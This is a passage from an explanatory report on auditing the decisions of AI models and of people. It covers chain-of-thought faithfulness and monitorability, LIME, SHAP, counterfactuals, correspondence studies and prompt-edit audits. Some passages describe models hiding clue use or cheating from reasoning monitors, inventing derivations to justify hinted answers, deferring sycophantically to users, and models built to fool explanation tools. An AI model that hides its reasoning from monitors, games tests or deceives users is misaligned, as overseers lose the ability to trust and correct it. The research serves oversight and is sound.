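Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a decision. They set four requirements for a faithful one: each step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, the text should disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should be sound. It need not describe every internal operation. Some failures are visible in the text. In one example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without noting the change. Its answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would not reach it.

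They also worry about how people use these texts. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and 21.7% made a central claim that depends on the text reflecting the model's computation. Fourteen of the 35 medical papers did.

METR replies that oversight doesn't need a model's written reasoning to be faithful in every case. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that the model uses for work too complicated to do without writing. If a model needs the scratchpad to do something harmful, overseers should be able to detect this by reading it.

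To test this, METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so that a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues stated the answer. Others required a calculation, such as counting the letters and spaces in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR looked at 21,272 runs in which the model could not have worked out the clue without writing out its reasoning. It found only three in which the text plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

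This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". If the model writes "in a dream I saw" that 8 and 2 should be multiplied, and then adds 7 to get 23, the text passes because it includes the calculation. An auditor would learn how the model reached 23 but would get a false account of where the numbers came from.

METR also gave OpenAI's o3 each problem without the clue, along with the model's written reasoning and answer, and had it judge whether the model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it had not. Specialists spent 119 hours writing prompts to make the models hide what they were doing, but could not get them to evade detection. However, the instructions had pressed the models to use the clues, and the runs without clues involved easier problems,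 so o3 may have relied on other differences between the runs.

METR's results are least helpful for the decisions that concern lenders and employers. METR says the text may reveal nothing when the behaviour is simple, and its examples include taking a protected characteristic into account when reading a CV. A model can mark down an applicant for their address in one step, without the many steps that planning a sabotage requires. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for monitoring. The two sides disagree more about which failures matter than about what the text contains.

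### What a monitor can detect

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity". A behaviour is monitorable if a particular reader, human or machine, can detect it from the text or the answer more accurately than some simple baseline. Monitorability can differ from faithfulness because it depends on the reader as well as the text.

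*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model on finding security flaws in computer code. Experiments on the model's internal workings gave some evidence that the reasoning it wrote affected its verdicts. Three OpenAI models then acted as a jury, with access to the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury's grades matched a human expert's 42% of the time, while grading everything "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted the model's claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a piece of text. This was impossible because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

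In the other experiment, a monitor identified the answers that a hint had changed. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success was not evidence that the reasoning text had helped.

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a bank's model makes 100,000 decisions and uses a forbidden shortcut in 100 of them. A monitor with METR's error rates would catch 99 of the 100, but it would also flag about 3,800 decisions that didn't use the shortcut, so only about one flag in forty would be correct. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can fail even when the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach its answer.

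A bank could not settle whether a model's written reasoning shows why it answered by reading the developers' reports. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety reports.

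### Training for faithful reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward depends only on a correct final answer, the reasoning text doesn't have to be accurate or even useful. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. After training, the text had less effect on the answer for 19 kinds, and for 17 it was harder for another model to work out the answer from the text alone. Where both measures were low after training, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well, so the model had probably learned to solve those puzzles without the text.

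Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also raised them by first training the model on a few good examples of reasoning, or by adding the two measures to the reward, which did not reduce accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

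Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded faithfulness more directly. They ran a model on questions with and without an added cue, such as the user's opinion. A second model read the reasoning the first had written with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state whether the cue had influenced its answer. Hase and Potts then trained the first model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that did not.

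On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The false-alarm rate matters because a model that attributed every answer to the user's opinion would also score well on detection. In another example, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut, and said they thought not. Before training, the model argued that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and typically unacceptable, then "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still gave the same answer, so the training had exposed its deference to the user but not removed it.

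The gains were much smaller on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking which option is least likely instead of most likely. The accuracy of predictions rose by about 2 points, whereas with planted cues a score combining detections and false alarms rose by about 35. On two of the four datasets, even the 2-point gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning text. Training on one kind of change did not help with the other. Training also did little for cues that argued against an option, such as a fake note marking it incorrect, raising the combined score only from 53% to 57%.

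A bank could use this method to make its model disclose when an applicant's address influenced its decision, because the bank can run each application with and without the address. The results give the bank much less reason to expect the model to disclose a factor that nobody thought to include in the training.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to avoid having to name the factors. Their method has the model write several chains of thought for one question, each followed by an answer, and rewards a text if its answer is more likely after it than after the others. For a one-word answer,

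reward = log [ P(answer after its own text) / average P(answer after each text) ]

Suppose there are four texts, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own text and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the text would have made no difference and the reward would be 0. A penalty also discourages changes in how the model answers after a given text, because the model could otherwise develop a private code.

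Anwar and colleagues applied this training to a model that they had previously trained to cheat on programming tests while keeping the cheating out of its reasoning. Afterward, a monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, but still missed most of it. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

### Minutes of a meeting

Public bodies already rely on records with many of these weaknesses. A committee's minutes can accurately set out the argument that changed members' minds, but they can also leave out a phone call from the minister or present the decision in the terms most likely to survive a legal challenge. Members usually read the minutes at their next meeting and can object to them. A chain of thought lacks this safeguard because nobody else observed the reasoning it describes. Researchers can, however, rerun the model with a sentence removed to see whether its answer changes, which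 is impossible with a meeting.

A company may also publish only a summary of the reasoning that drops hesitations and corrections, as Li and colleagues point out. The final answer, which may be all an applicant sees, can leave out even more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 responses that matched a misleading hint and searched them for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of them, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user, and the reverse happened in only 0.5%. The search was crude, since it counted words such as "pattern" and "source", but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it.

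Like meeting minutes written to persuade, a chain of thought can justify an answer without showing how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem in which researchers included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but when researchers traced its internal calculation, they found that it had started from the hint and invented a value of 0.8 to reach that answer.

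If the health board's model wrote out the sums for the two sites, it probably needed at least some of them to reach the totals of 62 and 64, and the board can check the arithmetic either way. The weight of 0.5 that the model gave to access, in the line above the sums, deserves less trust. The model could have produced that figure in a single step, for reasons it never wrote down, and a slightly higher weight would have put Site A ahead.

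## What can be inferred about a decider from inputs and outputs?

The health board could check that weight of 0.5 without relying on anything the model writes. It could give the model a few hundred pairs of sites, record which site the model picks from each pair, and infer how much weight the model gave to access. Psychologists began studying clinicians this way in the 1950s. Many tools that engineers now use to explain learned models use the same method and have the same weaknesses.

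### Capturing a policy

Psychologists call this method policy capturing, and researchers also used it on the stockbrokers and doctors. The captured policy is the set of weights that best predicts the person's decisions from cues in the cases, such as the seriousness of an offence. Researchers usually find these weights with a statistical procedure called regression.

*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a study in which Dhami and Ayton sent 41 invented bail cases to 81 British judges, who chose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions, and custody. Nine cues varied from case to case. Seven cases were repeats, which showed how consistent each judge was, and the researchers set aside seven others to test the policies inferred from the judges' decisions. The judges also ranked the cues by importance, so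 that the researchers could compare these rankings with the judges' decisions.

In studies of this kind, a regression usually predicts the decisions well, using only about three cues on average. In 1964 Kenneth Hammond, who pioneered the method, and his colleagues concluded that clinicians reasoned almost exactly as a regression calculates. Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasised regression. Other researchers, including Dhami and Ayton, successfully modelled decisions with simple rules in which a single cue can determine the outcome.

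Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called regression models of judgement "paramorphic" because they can predict what a judge will decide without describing how the judge gets there. A good fit therefore proves little about how the judge decides. The term comes from mineralogy, where calcite that forms from aragonite is called a paramorph. Both minerals are calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, so knowing the chemical formula is not enough to identify which mineral a sample is.

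Hoffman's illustration uses two cues, X and Y, and two rules:

J = X + Y

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

One rule adds the cues X and Y, while the other squares them, multiplies them and takes a root. They give the same answer whenever X + Y is not negative, so no number of judgements observed in those cases could show which rule the judge was using.

Hoffman also tried to model a psychologist, "D", who rated how sociable people were from eight personality scores. D described the method in detail, saying that extreme scores mattered most and certain scores counted only in pairs. A model built to that description correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings, but a plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are. By Hoffman's own argument, though, this result can't establish whether D's account was accurate. D may have looked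 for patterns, and a weighted sum may have approximated them better than Hoffman's translation of D's words.

### Models that beat the people they copy

A model fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each used personality-test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, and then compared the psychologists' ratings and the models' ratings with the diagnoses.

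Goldberg's models of individual psychologists did better than the psychologists themselves in 86% of comparisons. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. Even when Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models did better 72% of the time.

The models won because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same file differently on different days, while a model always applies the same weights. On the other hand, the model loses any real skill that a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg's formula separates the two effects:

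model's advantage = G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and Rₛ is how well the fitted model predicts the psychologist (0.77). G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions (0.68). C measures the extent to which the psychologist's departures from the model were in the right direction (0.08). With these averages, the model's consistency raises its accuracy relative to the psychologist's by about 0.07, and leaving out the skill in those departures lowers it by about 0.05.

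The improvement was small compared with what other methods achieved. A weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings reached 0.35, and a model of that average reached only 0.33, because averaging had already cancelled most of the random error.

The models are more accurate than the psychologists because they leave out part of what the psychologists did. This is a problem for an auditor, because if a psychologist misjudged a patient on a bad day, the model of that psychologist's judgments would contain no trace of the mistake.

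### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations

Engineers who cannot follow a learned model's workings can also fit a readable surrogate model to its outputs. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, use "fidelity" for how accurately a surrogate imitates the black box. Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness, since a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still be paramorphic, matching the model's outputs without reproducing the process behind them.

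A surrogate for a whole model may be too crude to be useful, so several methods explain one decision at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one called LIME. It first describes the input as a list of features that people can understand, such as the words in an email. It then makes thousands of altered copies by removing features at random, and runs the model on each copy. Copies that are closer to the original get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a weighted sum g to the model's outputs f by minimising

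Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy and π(z) is its closeness to the original. A limit on the number of features keeps the result short enough to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program correctly classified 94% of posts it had not seen. But LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them about atheism. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this problem.

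SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of features, S runs through every set of the other features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. In other words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the output changes when feature i appears, and takes the average. Since most models cannot run with gaps in their input, the software usually fills the gaps with values from other cases.

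Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's way of dividing a model's output among its features is the only one that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, missing features must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that a suitably weighted regression can calculate the shares, so SHAP is closely related to policy capturing.

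Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people a counterfactual explanation instead, a form the CJEU has since suggested may be enough under the GDPR. It describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. To find one, a computer looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

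λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input x. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

### One loan, several explanations

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and no arrears. An applicant who meets both conditions gets the loan, and someone asks how much each condition contributed to the approval.

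The Shapley calculation starts from a baseline of someone with a low income and arrears, whose output is 0. If income is changed to high first, the output stays at 0, and removing the arrears then raises it to 1. In the other order, the whole increase is attributed to income. Averaging the two orders gives each factor one half.

The answer changes if the baseline is the average applicant. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, four-fifths have no arrears, and the two are unrelated, so the bank approves the 40% who have both. Learning first that an applicant has a high income raises the chance of approval from 0.4 to 0.8. If the absence of arrears is already known, it raises the chance from 0.5 to 1. The average increase is 0.45 for high income and, by the same calculation, 0.15 for the absence of arrears.

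LIME would fit a weighted sum to the four possible combinations of the two factors. If each removed factor divides a combination's weight by four, both factors get a coefficient of 0.8.

| Method | High income | No arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, compared with someone who has neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, compared with the average applicant | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Would losing this factor reverse the approval? | Yes | Yes |

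All these answers are correct, but none of them states the bank's rule. An applicant who saw two halves might think a high income gets them halfway to a loan, when on its own it doesn't help at all. One who saw 0.45 and 0.15 might not worry much about falling into arrears.

### A cue that counts for nothing, or for a lot

The cues in the loan example were unrelated, but in real files they often rise and fall together. Hoffman warned about this using figures from a statistics textbook. Those figures could describe a loan officer who rates applicants after seeing their income and age. The ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with income and 0 with age. Income and age have a correlation of 0.707, so older applicants tend to earn more.

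A regression gives income a weight of 0.80 and age a weight of −0.566. Hoffman preferred "relative weights". Each is the regression weight multiplied by the cue's correlation with the ratings, then divided by the share of the variation that the regression explains, which is 0.32 here.

| | Income | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ratings | 0.4 | 0 |
| Regression weight | 0.80 | −0.566 |
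| Relative weight | (0.80 × 0.4) / 0.32 = 1 | (−0.566 × 0) / 0.32 = 0 |

Regression and relative weights are both sound ways to analyze the same ratings by the officer, but they give different results for age. In the regression, an older applicant gets a much lower rating than a younger one with the same income. The relative weight of age, which measures how much of the variation in ratings goes with age, is zero because older applicants' higher incomes cancel out the penalty.

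Hoffman distrusted regression weights because a cue the judge never saw can still receive a large one. But an investigator who used Hoffman's formula to look for age discrimination would clear this officer. Sending the officer the same file twice with different ages would be a better test.

### When explanations disagree

Data scientists often meet such conflicts at work. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 people who used these methods at American technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee had two explanations for the refusal of a loan, and a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

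Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for explaining a model's output on four datasets: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods that measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. On criminal records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two of the sensitivity methods was 0.001. The methods generally disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on simpler models.

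Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the methods answer different questions, as they did for the loan. But users don't know which answer they need. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, 86% of the responses amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't know.

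LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction because, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out, it depends on a random sample of altered copies of the input. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different methods give more similar explanations. That would make the explanations less confusing for users, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

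Counterfactual explanations also depend on how someone chooses to define a small change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. They then looked for small changes that would have given an average prediction to a Black student with an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. One measure of distance produced an impossible grade average of 5.3, an exam score of 28.9 and a change of race to white. Another kept the grade average at 3.3 but raised the exam score to 33.5 and also changed the student's race to white.

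Both explanations showed that the network used race. The white students' explanations did not include race, although the same network had evaluated those students. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

### Choosing or faking an explanation

A bank can cite income to hide its use of a postcode, and it can also obscure a factor by choosing the comparison behind a Shapley value. In the loan example, comparing everyone with the average applicant would draw attention away from arrears. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that there is no single correct explanation that an applicant could hold a company to, so the company can, without tampering with anything, choose one that is hard to contest.

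A company can also tamper with the model. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, many of which resemble no real person, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that recognise artificial cases. Such a model applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to the artificial cases, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless rule. Volkswagen cheated in diesel emissions tests in much the same way. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack, but an auditor who relies on a published explanation method should assume that the company also knows about the method.

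### Equally accurate models with different reasons

An honest company may also have had several models to choose from. Among 1,000 past borrowers, for example, 200 might have had arrears and 200 might have lived in certain districts, with 180 in both groups. One model refuses people with arrears, and another refuses people from those districts. The two models make the same decision for 960 of the 1,000. If the 20 people who only had arrears repaid as often as the 20 who only lived in the districts, they are equally accurate.

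The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. In the example, whether 40 people get a loan depends on which model the bank chooses. Another 180 are refused under both models, but the reason is easy to defend under one and may be unlawful under the other. Applicants would not learn from a perfectly faithful explanation of the bank's chosen model that an equally good one had been available.

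Real credit scores can differ much more than this. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across three American credit agencies. The agencies may hold different data about the same person, so differences between their models may not explain the whole gap.

### What an attribution cannot show

Better software will not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that divide a model's output among its features and satisfy two conditions. First, the shares must add up to the difference between this output and the average output. Second, if a model just adds up separate effects, each feature's share must be what it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP satisfies both, as does Integrated Gradients,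 another popular method.

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on income alone, and the score rises with income up to £50,000 and then falls, perhaps because richer customers repay early and pay less interest. The average score is 30, and an applicant who earns £60,000 scores 55, so income's share must be 55 − 30 = +25. Earning more would lower this applicant's score, although the applicant would naturally take the +25 to mean that it would help. The share compares this applicant with the average one, and doesn't show what a small change in income would do.

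Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the problem is general. A sufficiently flexible model can combine any share of the output credited to a feature with any pattern of behaviour near a case, because its behaviour elsewhere can be adjusted to fit. Someone who sees only the shares is therefore not guaranteed to do better than chance at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature matters near that case at all.

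Even in a family of very simple curves, the share had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. The general result covers only the worst case, and the methods might be more reliable on ordinary models. In experiments on neural networks trained on real data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at both tasks. Simpler methods such as LIME could do better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

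The methods do work when a model only adds up points. SHAP's value for each factor is then the applicant's points minus the average applicant's points for that factor. Some American credit notices use the same calculation with a different comparison group. For more complicated models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, an applicant who wonders whether a higher income would help needs someone to run the model with higher incomes.

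### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks important decisions should not depend on inferring how a model works from its inputs and outputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she argues that a surrogate, a second model built to imitate the original, must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original perfectly could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and even when the two agree, they may use different features.

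Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. Her objection applies to ProPublica's account of how COMPAS works, but not to its separate finding, which Guidotti and colleagues report, that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones.

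Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read. The program CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced a model with three rules. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or have more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

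Short models are also easier to apply correctly. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain important decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version of this rule would require companies to report how accurate a readable model would be.

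Black boxes are usually defended as more accurate. Lundberg and Lee say that complex models often do best on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues say the same of neural networks. Rudin accepts this for images, but says the difference is usually small when the data consist of meaningful, named features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1%, and readable results helped her team find errors in the data. She says she has never met an important decision that needed a black box. She bases this on her own projects, though they ranged across healthcare, criminal justice and finance.

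Ribeiro and colleagues raise a different objection, that nobody can take in a weighted sum with thousands of features, even though its form is simple. Guidotti and colleagues note that readability also depends on the reader. A specialist with a free afternoon can understand more than a judge with ten minutes.

These replies are strongest for language models, which can read a consultation response or a medical history that nobody has turned into named features. They are weaker when the features are already in a table. In Freedman and Toni's 2026 experiments, readable weights failed to predict about a fifth of the language models' choices, even with just four labelled attributes. A bank that already has its features in a table could fit a short formula to its repayment records instead of asking a language model and then trying to explain the answer. Goldberg's weighted sum, fitted directly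 to the diagnoses, was more accurate than any of the 29 psychologists or the models of their judgments.

A readable model can still be unfair. The bank's model had an unfair 30-point postcode penalty, but a lawyer could find it by reading one line.

### Fitted models as the measure of truth

In the experiments on self-report, researchers checked what people and language models said against fitted weights, so their measure of truth was a captured policy. The verdict can depend heavily on the formula used to calculate the weights. If the loan officer says that age makes no difference, that report is completely right by the relative weights and badly wrong by the regression. Researchers can avoid this conflict by inventing cases in which the cues are unrelated, because both formulas then rank the cues in the same order, but they can't do this when they study real files.

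Even a very good fit does not show that people add up weighted cues, which is how researchers assumed the stockbrokers and doctors decided. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned a rule that was deliberately not a weighted sum. One person's answers reached a correlation of 0.84 with the correct ones, and a weighted sum fitted to that person's answers reached 0.89. If the person had claimed to be looking for patterns, a researcher who trusted the fitted model might have recorded that claim as false.

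Morris and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing for six methods, though someone may have used a seventh. Plunkett and colleagues reduced it by choosing the weights themselves. For choices that nobody designed in advance, the best check is a counterfactual test, such as deleting single attributes, as Freedman and Toni did.

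## How does auditing a model differ from auditing a person?

A counterfactual test requires the same decider to judge a case twice, with one detail changed. An engineer can save a copy of the health board's language model, run it on the two clinic sites, then lengthen the journey to Site A by five minutes and run it again. The first run does not affect the second. The chair of the board, by contrast, would remember the first case and try to be consistent. Researchers can hide a few repeated cases in a long series, as Dhami and Ayton did with their judges, but they cannot do that thousands of times.

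Some checks work better on people than on models. An investigator can ask a loan officer what the policy required and whether she read the whole file, and the risk of losing her job gives her a reason not to lie. A model will answer the same questions, but it doesn't have that incentive to be truthful.

| Check | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a case | Rarely, and only in disguise | As often as the auditor likes, from a saved copy |
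| Change one detail | Usually needs a different person for each version | The same copy takes both versions |
| Look inside | Reveals almost nothing about a single decision | Every internal number, if the owner allows it |
| Ask about duties | Yes, under oath if necessary | It answers, but lying costs it nothing |
| Penalise | The person, the employer or both | Only the company that built or used it |
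| Judge a long record | Often decades of decisions | Often months, until a new version replaces it |

### Matched applications

Auditors can keep people's memories from affecting an audit by sending the two versions of a case to different people. In a correspondence study, researchers answer job advertisements with invented applications that are alike on average except for one trait. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 CVs to about 1,300 advertisers in Boston and Chicago, and randomly assigned each CV a name more common among white or among Black Americans.

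Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. That is about one call for every ten CVs, compared with one for every fifteen. A stronger CV raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones.

The study did not need the employers' reasons, but it could not show which employers had discriminated, because most received only four CVs. Researchers would have to send a single employer about 1,100 CVs with each kind of name to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported on 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, about 770 each. They found an average gap of 2.1 percentage points and identified 23 companies that discriminated against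 Black applicants.

An auditor with access to a hiring model could run a larger test in an afternoon and see for each CV whether changing the name changed the result. Some weaknesses of the method would remain. A name can suggest social class as well as race, so changing it may change both. The employers in these studies also did not know they were being tested, and an auditor cannot always assume the same about a model.

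### Several professionals, one case

A noise audit gives the same case to several professionals and measures how far they disagree. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same invented customers. Two underwriters typically differed by 55% of the average of their two figures. For example, one might ask for $9,500 and the other $16,700, a difference of $7,200 on an average of $13,100. Claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, differed by 43%. The company's executives had expected differences of about 10%.

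Customers' prices depended heavily on which underwriter happened to be free, so people could see that something was wrong without knowing the correct premium. The audit could not show whether the premiums were too high on average.

A company can run a noise audit on a model by giving it the same file many times. Freedman and Toni's models were often inconsistent, but a model that always gives the same answer may be repeating a mistake. A hundred underwriters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a company's customers. If one model replaces them, its mistakes affect every customer in the same way, and a noise audit will not find them.

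### A score for sick patients

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital they studied automatically selected those in the top 3%. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Giving equally sick patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

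The program did not use race as an input. Its makers had designed it to predict each patient's future medical costs, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. It still underestimated how sick the Black patients were, because their care cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. This difference was partly due to Black patients having less access to care.

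Obermeyer and colleagues could find the program's racial bias because, unusually, they had its scores, the data that went into them, the quantity it was meant to predict, and the patients' later health and costs. The scores mattered most, because they let the researchers compare Black and white patients whom the program had rated as equally needy. The researchers did not have to follow the program's calculations. A doctor who refers some patients and not others leaves no such score for those not referred. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. No comparable change can be made to the employers who ignored Lakisha's CV.

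### Finding causes by editing prompts

Obermeyer and colleagues already suspected a racial gap, but auditors often don't know what to look for. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that helps by searching a language model's responses for odd behaviour and then editing the prompt, the text the model receives, to look for the cause.

The system collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags anything unexpected that happens at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on. The investigating model then makes 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, some to test its favoured explanation and some to test rival ones. After each edit, the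 system collects 30 new responses, and a third model answers the fixed question for each. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the system discards explanations with weak support.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function that generates random numbers. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

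The programmer had named the two inputs "max" and "min", although the function does not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

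One model invented a file name when it should have reported that a file was missing. The cause was an instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model reported the missing file. A company that knew the cause could quickly fix the problem by deleting the instruction.

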